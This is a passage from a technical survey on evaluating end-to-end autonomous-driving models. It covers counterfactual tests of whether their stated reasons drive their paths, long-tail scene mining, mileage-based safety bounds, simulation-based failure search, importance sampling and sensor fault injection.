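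The benchmark also has a weakness, which Song and colleagues acknowledge. A model can score above 92 without seeing the road, so the test must contain few scenes in which seeing or reasoning matters, at least over three seconds. Their result is good evidence that models can learn to do without reasons on such a test, but weaker evidence that a model driving a truck would do so when it faces an unfamiliar hand signal.

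Ablations also compare separately trained models, so they cannot establish whether any one model uses its reasons. A model that learned to stop at red lights directly from the image could score the same as one that stops because it has written "the light is red", although only the second depends on its text. Conversely, training on reasons may have raised Alpamayo-R1's score by improving the internal features its path generator uses, even if the sentence it writes while driving has no effect.

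To find out whether a finished model uses its stated reasons, an evaluator has to change the text while keeping the model and scene fixed. Song and colleagues did this in a smaller test by replacing the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 92.17, but this score does not show how far each path moved.

### Five edits to the reasoning

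In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, measured that movement directly in four driving VLAs without retraining them. They ran ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM benchmark, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 on 349 driving events from the PhysicalAI-AV benchmark, and AutoVLA on both sets. Their version of Alpamayo-R1 had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with rewards.

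Each model first wrote its own reason. The researchers then changed the text in one of five ways and had the model generate a new path:

- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- *Mistake* uses a language model to rewrite the decision, for instance from nudging right to nudging left.
- *Negate* contradicts the decision with a fixed template, so that a reason to stop becomes a statement that the road is clear.
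- *Swap* inserts a decision from a different scene.

Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning. The effect of an edit T in a scene s is the movement it causes beyond that of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T(s)=D\big(a_T(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)-D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

Here a_self is the path that follows the model's own reason, a_T is the path after the edit, and a_para is the path after the paraphrase. D is the average distance between matching points on two paths.

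Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truck's stated reason is that the worker is waving it across. Changing the wave to a raised palm in that reason moves the path by 0.9 metres on average, and paraphrasing the reason moves it by 0.2 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 metres.

Manalu and colleagues compared each effect with the movement caused by blanking the model's cameras. If blanking moves the truck's path by 3.5 metres (also invented), the edit has 0.7 / 3.5 = 20% of that effect. The real results, averaged over three random seeds and converted to percentages, were:

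| Model and benchmark | Delete | Filler | Mistake | Negate | Swap | Movement after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.24 m |
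| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the removal of their text than to a change in its meaning. ORION's negative figure means that a reversed decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-R1 reacted clearly to only one of the three changes in meaning.

Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to all three, but deleting its reason had no more effect than rewording it. The model can evidently plan much the same path without a reason, but a wrong reason can still push the path off course. Its text therefore affects its driving, though the effect is fairly small by the researchers' measure. They conclude that these models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving.

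### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths that followed them. They selected cases in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and recorded the side on which the path ended:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |
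| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |

AutoVLA's text predicted its direction well, but changing the meaning of that text had little effect on the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could determine both the text and the path. An evaluator who only checked whether the text agreed with the path would have rated AutoVLA's explanations highly.

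The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test may not measure them fairly because their stated reasons often concern a small nudge within a lane. On a road that bends left, a vehicle that nudges right to pass a parked truck can still end up to the left of its initial heading.

Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a program to detect mismatches between Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons and its paths. They tried four AI models as judges and gave them either raw coordinates or positions relative to the lane. The judges' F1 scores, which account for both missed mismatches and false alarms and are 1 at best, ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 with raw coordinates and from 0.65 to 0.82 with lane positions. Some of the contradictions that Manalu and colleagues counted may therefore be cases where the car was only following a bend in the road.

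### Removing the object named in the reason

An explanation should also respond to changes in the scene. If the stated reason for the truck's crossing is the worker, the evaluator can erase the worker from the images and run the model again. Manalu and colleagues did this with the objects that Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA named in their reasons. They left out ORION because most DriveLM scenes had no single removable object that a model would name as relevant.

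For each object, the researchers extracted its name from the reason, located it with an object detector, and tracked its outline through every frame and camera view. People then corrected the outlines. To choose a program for removing the objects, the researchers had five people rate the results of three candidates for realism and completeness. ObjectClear won with an average of 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It also removes shadows, reflections and glare, which could otherwise reveal the missing object.

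The final set contained 157 object instances for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new reasons described the removed object as still present, which suggests that the models base their text on the images.

The paths were less consistent. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, its stated plan changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and do not give a rate for any of the three models, so the test shows that these failures occur but not how often.

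Panda and colleagues, whose work on Alpamayo 1 appeared earlier, removed 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 scenes and measured the path after each removal. They removed objects whether or not the model had named them. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48 metres and a car by 0.35 metres. The model also responded to some objects that a human driver would ignore, such as a tennis racket, which was the most influential object in one scene.

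### When the path should stay the same

A path that does not change after an edit does not always mean the explanation is bad. If the camera shows a pedestrian and the evaluator changes the text to "the road is clear", a safe truck should still stop. The evaluator learns from this that the text does not control the braking, but the result is not a driving fault. The paraphrase control does not solve this problem, because a paraphrase never contradicts the image. Deleting the text creates a different problem, because a model trained to write a reason before every path may have had no training examples with an empty reason.

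Editing an object out of the images can still leave traces of it in how vehicles move. Manalu and colleagues kept each vehicle's recorded motion, so a car that had been braking for a pedestrian was still braking after the pedestrian was removed. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's planned distance depends mainly on recent speed, so the recorded braking could be enough to keep the planned path unchanged. Other vehicles may also still be waiting for a person who has been removed. In the roadworks test, the evaluator should therefore start before the truck has reacted to the worker.

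Sometimes the object was never the only reason. Panda and colleagues describe scenes in which a person on a crossing and two red lights all call for a stop, so removing any one of them should change nothing. To deal with such cases, the evaluator needs to decide in advance what each removal ought to do. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, sort the objects in a scene into three kinds:

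- An *active* object affects the vehicle's present movement, so removing it should change the vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading. A green light at a junction is an example.
- A *dormant* object has no effect yet but could acquire one within half a second, such as a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb.
- A *distractor* is visible but has no plausible effect, such as a car parked well out of the way.

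Removing an object should change the truck's present movement only if that object is active. An evaluator can therefore penalise a truck for reacting to the parked car as well as for ignoring the light. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about such scenes, and also asked them for new paths under changed conditions, such as a red light instead of a green one. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to produce more accurate paths. When conditions changed, most models either overreacted or kept to their original path.

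The size of a path change can also be hard to interpret. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds if it keeps its speed, but stops after 25 metres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Switching between these decisions should move the end of the path by 39 metres, while switching from a small nudge right to a small nudge left might move it by only one metre. For Alpamayo-1.5, the *mistake* edit moved the end of the path by 2.09 metres on average. The model may have followed most of the small changes, or it may have followed a few of the large ones and ignored the rest. An evaluator would learn more by reporting how often the path matched the edited decision, separately for braking and steering.

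### Evidence of a stronger link

Other researchers have found that reasons have more influence in the Alpamayo family. Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, a study that edited models' reasons in a driving simulator and found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning causally shapes its actions, while ORION's does not. This agrees with the contrast Manalu and colleagues found between the two models and suggests that how strongly reasons affect actions depends on a model's design and training.

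Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path moved 5.3 times as far when the written reason changed as when it stayed the same. A changed reason is therefore a useful warning of a larger change in the path, but the result is weaker evidence that the reason determines the path, because a severe disturbance could change both independently.

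Developers can also train for a closer match between stated reasons and driving decisions. Foutter and colleagues rewarded their planner for keeping all five links of its chain consistent, and the overall pass rate rose from 27.7% to 61.4%, compared with 43.4% after training on path error alone. The average path error was about 4% higher with the consistency reward than without it.

They then used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The planner trained for consistency recognised the hazard and planned a suitable response because of it in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

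Rewards make a match more likely but do not guarantee one. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed constraints still come mainly from rule-based programs outside VLA planners. Once the model driving the truck at the roadworks has written that it will wait, such a program could reject any path that crosses the line. This would make the truck keep to its stated decision, but the program could not detect whether the model had mistaken the worker's wave for a raised palm.

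## Finding and testing rare situations

To test how the truck responds to a raised palm, an evaluator needs a scene that contains one, and the truck's recordings may have none. A few kinds of road situation account for most driving, and the rest form a long tail of situations that each occur very rarely. A long-tail sample is an example of a situation that is rare in the data but may matter for safety.

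### Rare, difficult and absent from training

Rarity depends on the roads, difficulty on the driving system, and absence on the training data. The three often overlap, but any of them can occur without the others:

| Situation | Rare on the truck's roads | Difficult for the truck | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hot-air balloon lands in a field beside the road | Yes | No | Probably |
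| The truck merges into dense traffic | No | Yes | No |
| The truck starts work in a city with trams | No | Perhaps | Yes, if its recordings come from cities without them |
| A worker raises a palm just after the vehicle ahead has crossed | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the 500 recordings described earlier |

A company that collects only rare scenes will miss ordinary ones that its software handles badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore want testers to check basic driving skills as well as extreme cases. Most driving is ordinary, so unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile. If they made up 1% of miles (an invented figure) and 10% of crashes,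 their crash rate per mile would be 11 times that of ordinary conditions.

### Why mileage is weak evidence about rare harm

Suppose a truck has the same small probability p of a serious failure in every mile. The probability that it drives n independent miles without one is:

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

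$$e^{-pn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To support a failure rate below 1 per 100 million miles, a fleet must therefore drive about 300 million miles without a failure. A hundred trucks that each covered 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years. If one failure occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need about 474 million miles in total. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) analyses the same setback for a software monitor, taking the assessor's prior beliefs into account. Under one set of these beliefs, a single failure reduces the assessor's confidence to zero.

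Kalra and Paddock estimated such distances for automated vehicles and concluded that driving them was impractical for developers, according to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026). By September 2026, however, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Even if a particular kind of failure had never happened in those miles, the upper bound on its rate would still be 1.1 per 100 million miles.

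For common kinds of harm, that mileage is much more informative. Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance, though they still depend on a fair choice of human drivers for comparison.

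The 3/n bound rests on four assumptions:

- The miles are independent. A hundred trips past the same roadworks are closer to one observation than to a hundred.
- The miles resemble future driving. If one mile in 10,000 passes a worker who is directing traffic, 300 million miles contain only 30,000 such miles. A clean record then supports a bound of 1 failure per 10,000 of those miles.
- Somebody notices and records every failure.
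- The system stays the same.

Software updates break the last assumption. If a company releases a new version every 10 million miles, a failure-free record for the current version supports, at best, an upper bound of 30 failures per 100 million miles. The company may argue that older miles should still count because most of the software hasn't changed. This is reasonable for an update to the fault logs, but harder to defend after the driving network is retrained, because retraining can change the network's response to any scene.

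### Estimating what remains unseen

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type nobody has yet recorded:

$$P(\text{new type})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

N₁/N estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen, where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among them. Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 encounters with roadworks, and 20 types of encounter appear once each. The estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%, so about 20 of the next 1,000 encounters should be of types missing from the first 1,000.

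To see why this works, suppose one encounter is removed at random. It would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if none of those were of the same type, which is true for 20 of the 1,000 encounters.

The result depends heavily on how the evaluator defines a type. Here are three ways of sorting the same 1,000 (invented) encounters:

| What defines a type | Types seen | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
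|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a worker gives a hand signal | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| The signal and the lane layout | 60 | 20 | 2% |
| The signal, layout, weather, time of day and position of the vehicle ahead | 400 | 150 | 15% |

The 0% is correct but useless, since every encounter either has a hand signal or doesn't. Many of the new types behind the 15% would be harmless, such as a familiar layout in drizzle instead of light rain. A sensible rule is to count two encounters as different types when the truck should act differently in them, or when there is reason to think its software might. The evaluator should choose the types before counting and report how the estimate changes with finer or coarser types.

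Repeated trips can also distort the estimate. If a truck passes the same strange roadworks every day for a month, that type of situation appears 30 times and looks familiar, so the evaluator should count sites instead of passes. The estimate covers how often new types will appear but not how dangerous they are, so the unseen 2% could contain most of the fatal situations or none of them.

### Mining logs with the network's own signals

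A fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so developers need a program to pick out the frames worth reviewing. With white-box access, the program can use signals from inside the driving system.

One such signal is embedding distance. An embedding is a list of activations that summarises a scene, and scenes that the network treats alike have embeddings close together. The program measures how far each logged frame is from its nearest neighbours in the training data and sends the most distant frames to a reviewer. If most frames are about 2 units from their neighbours and a frame of a worker on stilts is 9 units away, the training data probably has no close match for the worker. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy, from the section on coverage, is a similar measure. But the distance reflects only what the network represents. If the network barely encodes hand signals, a frame with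 a raised palm will have an embedding close to those of frames with a wave, and the program won't send it to a reviewer.

Measuring model disagreement requires several copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights. Suppose five copies process the same roadworks frame, and three plan to stop while two plan to drive on at 8 metres per second. This split suggests that the training data did not determine what to do. However, as with the networks in *DeepXplore*, disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the copies share, such as following the vehicle ahead across the line.

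Internal error is the difference between what a component predicted and what the log later records. If the prediction module predicts that an oncoming van will be 40 metres away in two seconds, and it is then 25 metres away, the error is 15 metres. Nobody has to label the frame, because the program can calculate the error from later frames. The program can also trace an object backwards through the log, and may find that the truck first detected a worker at 15 metres although the worker was in view from 60. It can't find a worker whom the truck never detected, unless another sensor or a safety driver detected them.

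A large embedding distance suggests that a situation was absent from training, while disagreement and internal error suggest that it is difficult. None of these signals measures how rare a situation is on the road. There is little evidence that testers of end-to-end models use them. In a survey of 100 people by Liao and colleagues, 20 worked on such models. None of those 20 reported white-box testing, although half reported grey-box testing.

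### Motional's nuReasoning dataset

In June 2026 the driverless-car company Motional released the first part of nuReasoning, a public collection of long-tail driving scenes. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, says the company selected 105 hours from 10,000 hours of human driving. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, describe the selection:

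1. Engineers filtered the logs and cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds each.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the front-camera video, assigned each clip to one or more scenario types, such as roadworks or an animal on the road, and scored it from 1 to 10.
3. Human experts reviewed every clip that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them.
4. The experts marked the moment at which the driver had to decide, and kept the ten seconds before and after it.

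This produced 20,000 clips. Gemini evaluated the video rather than the activations of a driving network, so this log mining does not use the internal signals described above.

An unusual element could score 5 or more only if it changed how the vehicle drove. A person in a costume on the pavement would count only if the driver responded, for example by braking. This rule works well for logs of competent human drivers, but it could hide the worst cases in logs of an automated truck. If the truck failed to detect a worker and drove on, its behaviour would not change and the event would get a low score.

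Most of the selected clips are only moderately unusual. About 81% scored 5 or 6, which requires a clear reaction but not a near-collision. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10. Roadworks, which are difficult but not especially rare, make up a large share, partly because they were common in the logs.

Huang and colleagues used the clips to train nuVLA, a VLA model, with and without labels that explain the scene, the driver's decision and the likely results of other actions. Training with the labels raised its planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100 and cut its average path error from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. The model did not write out reasons while planning. A version that did so scored slightly lower than its counterpart (70.23 against 70.91) and took more than eight times as long.

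The experiments also give some idea of how much scores drop when situations are missing from training. Without the explanatory labels, nuVLA scored 64.98 after training on these clips, but 52.63 after training on the more ordinary recordings in NAVSIM. Differences in cameras may explain part of the gap. When the researchers capped roadworks at 20% of the training clips, the full model's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, though the cap also left it with less data.

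These scores are limited evidence of safety. The tests are open-loop, and the score gives similarity to the recorded driver more weight than anything except collisions and leaving the road. The labelling instructions also required Gemini to treat the driver's path as correct. If a traffic signal seemed to conflict with the path, Gemini had to interpret the scene in a way that justified the path. Human reviewers checked the labels afterwards, but labelling this way could easily produce a plausible excuse for a driver's mistake.

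### Searching for failures in simulation

Logs contain only what has already happened. A scenario search, like the one in ScenicRules, varies the details of a scene to find dangerous versions of it. At the roadworks, the program might vary the worker's position, the speed of the oncoming van and the moment when the wave turns into a raised palm. After each run it records the smallest gap between the truck and anyone else, then combines and alters the most dangerous scenes to make new ones. An evaluator with white-box access could also guide the search with an internal quantity, such as the difference between the penalties the system assigns to waiting and crossing.

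Detailed simulators make such a search slow, while fast ones leave out much of the physics and often give the planner perfect information about nearby objects. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) combined a fast and a detailed simulator. They first ran 592 scenes in both and trained a small classifier to predict when the two would agree on whether the vehicle failed. During the search, they ran a scene in the fast simulator if the classifier's estimated probability of agreement was above 0.8, and otherwise in the detailed one.

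They tested two driving systems: Autoware Mini, in scenes with a crossing pedestrian or a car cutting in, and the motion planner FrenetiX, in a motorway lane change. The surrogate method in the table uses a model to predict how dangerous a scene will be and skips the simulation when the prediction seems reliable. The figures are average failures per run, all confirmed in the detailed simulator, and every method had the same time limit within a scene:

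| Scene | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and used that simulator 31% less. Most of the additional failures seem to come from using two simulators rather than from the classifier, which Sorokin and colleagues credit. SimFusion found 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random, which implies that even the random version found roughly twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

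A count of failures can also include many versions of the same failure. In the pedestrian scene, SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the groups the researchers identified, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. But they were less evenly spread, with an entropy of 43% against 80%, so a few groups accounted for many of the 247 failures. "Failure" is also a broad term here, which in the lane-change scene included stopping more than two metres from the goal.

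Passes in the fast simulator are weak evidence of safety. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of them in the detailed simulator, 20% of the passes from the pedestrian scene and 16% from the lane change failed. This error rate may be acceptable when searching for faults to repair, but not when estimating how often the vehicle fails.

### Keeping the test fair: CCTest and the CARLA Leaderboard

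A search can easily produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a van swerving into a truck's side from half a metre away. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using tests that always leave the vehicle a safe option.

Suppose a car at a yield sign needs 4 seconds to clear a junction, and another vehicle approaches at the speed limit of 10 metres per second, covering 40 metres in that time. The car can cross safely if the other vehicle starts at least 40 metres away and there is room to stop beyond the junction. Otherwise the car can wait, as long as it can brake before the junction. CCTest calculates this boundary from the car's acceleration and braking, then concentrates its tests around it, where the choice between waiting and crossing is hardest.

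Li and colleagues compared CCTest with the Leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the Leaderboard, a vehicle drives along routes with ordinary traffic and staged hazards. Its score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A vehicle that completes 90% of a route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

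The researchers tested four end-to-end models on four Leaderboard benchmarks. They also used CCTest to test the models in merging, lane changes, and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights, running each CCTest case five times.

| Model | Leaderboard scores | Main CCTest findings |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 to 79.5 | Collisions when merging, changing lanes and crossing at yield signs |
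| Transfuser | 49.1 to 76.1 | Collisions when merging and at yield signs; would not change lanes even when it was safe |
| MILE | 10.0 to 65.9 | Collisions when merging and at yield signs; would not change lanes even when it was safe |
| LMDrive | 19.5 to 41.5 | As for MILE, and it often left its route or the road at junctions |

InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no merging collisions on the Leaderboard. Other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in its ordinary traffic, but these lowered the score as much as the rest. In CCTest, the model under test drives every moving vehicle, so any collision is evidence against that model.

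CCTest missed faults in easier situations. Its traffic-light tests begin as the light turns yellow, and InterFuser and MILE usually crossed safely before the other road got a green light. The Leaderboard detected that both models also drove through lights that were already red. They had passed the CCTest cases by ignoring the light, which a probe for the light's colour or a counterfactual test could have revealed.

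Some models failed a test after passing a harder version of it. In one merging test, five runs of InterFuser from the same starting point produced four different verdicts, from a safe wait to a collision, so a single pass near the boundary is weak evidence that a model is safe there. All four models had top speeds of 4 to 6.5 metres per second, so their results may not apply to a truck on a motorway.

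### Turning deliberate tests into a failure rate

A tester who fills half the simulations with dangerous scenes will see far more crashes than occur on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. If p(x) is the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, each result gets the weight p(x)/q(x):

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

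Here f is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a worker changes a wave to a raised palm at the last moment in 1 of every 10,000 roadworks encounters, and the tester includes this change in half of 1,000 simulations. The results might be:

| Encounter | p | q | Weight | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-moment change | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 500 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 500 | 0 |

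The unweighted crash rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The weighted estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 crash per 100,000 encounters. At that rate, a tester who sampled encounters at their natural frequency would need about 5 million simulations to see 50 crashes.

That estimate is uncertain because ordinary encounters carry so much weight in it. A single crash in the 500 ordinary runs would have raised it to about 1 in 500. By the 3/n bound, 500 runs without a crash rule out only crash rates above 0.6%, so the true rate could be hundreds of times the estimate. This is a serious concern if, as Liu and colleagues report, most crashes happen in ordinary conditions. The tester needs many more ordinary runs, or a way to choose the ones in which a crash is plausible. Weighting cannot correct for a scene that never appears, so the test must also give some probability to every scene that could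 cause a crash.

Liu and colleagues use importance sampling in their Driving Intelligence Test. They build a model of normal traffic from recorded driving, make other vehicles behave dangerously more often, and then weight the results to estimate the crash rate in the original model. A separate test, similar to a driving-licence exam, checks basic skills in scenes chosen beforehand. Both are black-box tests, which the researchers favour because an outside assessor can apply them to any vehicle without knowing its internals.

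### Whether simulated scenes match the road

A failure rate measured in simulation may not hold on the road, because simulated scenes may look different from real ones and occur at different frequencies. Results can also differ between simulators. Sorokin and colleagues found that results from their fast and detailed simulators matched in 78.5% of scenes for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, with the mismatches concentrated in dangerous scenes. The detailed simulators were the reference in these comparisons, but they also only approximate the road.

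Generated scenes add another source of error. Li and colleagues mention programs that turn accident reports into adjustable scenes, and others that learn from recorded traffic to produce new vehicle movements. Such programs could generate a raised palm behind a vehicle that has just crossed, the combination missing from the 500 recordings, but they could also give the worker an impossible arm or change the cones at the same time.

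White-box access lets an evaluator check more directly whether a simulator is realistic. The evaluator rebuilds a recorded encounter with a worker in the simulator, runs the truck's software on both versions, and compares the detected objects, embeddings and planned paths. If the software detects the real worker at 60 metres and the simulated one at 90, the simulator is making the task too easy. If the paths match but the embeddings are far apart, the software may have produced the same path in a different way, and the paths may not match in other scenes.

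The frequencies are harder to check. Huang and colleagues state that nuReasoning does not reflect how often its situations occur in routine driving, and SimFusion and CCTest are designed to concentrate on dangerous scenes, so none of them gives a failure rate for the road. Importance sampling can produce a rate only if someone knows p(x), and recordings contain the least information about rare events. If a fleet had recorded 1,000 independent roadworks encounters without a last-moment change of signal, the upper bound on the frequency of such changes would be 3 in 1,000. That is 30 times the 1 in 10,000 assumed in the example, and it would raise the estimated crash rate from 1 in 100,000 encounters to about 1 in 3,300.

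## Testing responses to faults and unfamiliar inputs

An evaluator needs to know how a truck responds when a component fails and when its cameras show something unlike anything in training. A rare scene can confuse a truck even when its cameras and software all work. An abnormal response is an unsafe or unexpected reaction to a fault, an unfamiliar input or an ordinary one. A response to a fault or an unfamiliar input is not abnormal if it is safe and expected, as when a truck slows down because its camera has failed.

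| Input | Reasonable response | Abnormal response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing | Wait for the lights to go off | Drive past the bus |
| Unfamiliar: thick smoke covers the road | Slow down and stay out of the smoke | Drive in at normal speed |
| Fault: the front camera freezes | Slow down and use the other sensors to reach a safe place | Keep driving on the last image |

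Waymo's robotaxis have had a fault that tests with broken sensors and strange objects would not have found, because it occurred with ordinary inputs. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes the cars driving past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, reported no collisions and described the cars' sensors as fully functional. Waymo finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the installation was finished.

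### Following a failure through the system

Suppose the automated truck approaches the roadworks at 8 metres per second. Its front camera freezes when the worker is 40 metres away and waving, and one second later the worker raises a palm. After another second, the logs might contain the following:

| Layer | Log entry | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The last 20 frames are identical | The scene has changed |
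| Perception | Worker waving, 40 metres ahead | Palm raised, 24 metres ahead |
| Prediction | Worker will keep waving | Worker will keep the palm raised |
| Planning | Cross the solid line | The truck should stop |
| Control | Steering within 2 centimetres of the plan | Correct |

A witness would see only the truck crossing. The control log shows that the truck followed its plan accurately. The plan was right for a waving worker, and the perception output matched the image from the camera. To find where a failure began, the evaluator looks for the earliest component whose output was wrong although its input was right. Here that is the camera, but its log shows the failure only if the system numbers the frames or otherwise records that they are identical. Without that record, the evaluator can still suspect a fault because the distance to the worker in the perception log has not changed, although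 the truck has moved 16 metres.

The evaluator can confirm the diagnosis by giving the perception component the correct images and rerunning the components that follow it. If the truck now stops, the frozen camera explains the crossing. If it still crosses, there is a second fault. The components' clocks also have to agree, or the logs may show an effect before its cause.

Errors can grow as they pass from one module to the next. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes simulated crashes of Baidu's Apollo that began when another vehicle encroached on its lane. The planner responded with a sharp avoidance path, which made the control module oscillate. The oscillations grew until the car left its lane and hit a wall, pole or bench. Someone who read only the end of the log would probably blame the control module.

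### Injecting faults on purpose

Testers do not have to wait for a camera to freeze. In fault injection, they cause the failure themselves:

1. Choose a component and the output to corrupt or delay, such as the measured distance to the vehicle ahead.
2. Set the size of the error, the condition that triggers it and its duration.
3. Run the scenario without the fault, then again with it.
4. Record when the fault began, when the system detected it, when the vehicle reacted, and whether it recovered or reached a minimal risk condition (a stable state, such as a safe stop, for a vehicle that cannot continue).
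5. Repeat with other sizes and starting times.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks this way. For example, when the car crossed a misleading patch on the road, the program changed perception's predicted road curvature by 3%. This tests how the rest of the system responds to a wrong value, but not whether a real patch would produce that value.

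The run without the fault matters because some scenarios end badly anyway. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted a violation only if the faulty run was unsafe and the fault-free run was safe. "Unsafe" covered collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. They injected 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault into Apollo (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). For each kind, they used 100 scenarios and searched for harmful settings of the fault. These are some of the average numbers of violations over ten repetitions:

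| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor knocked to a different angle | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

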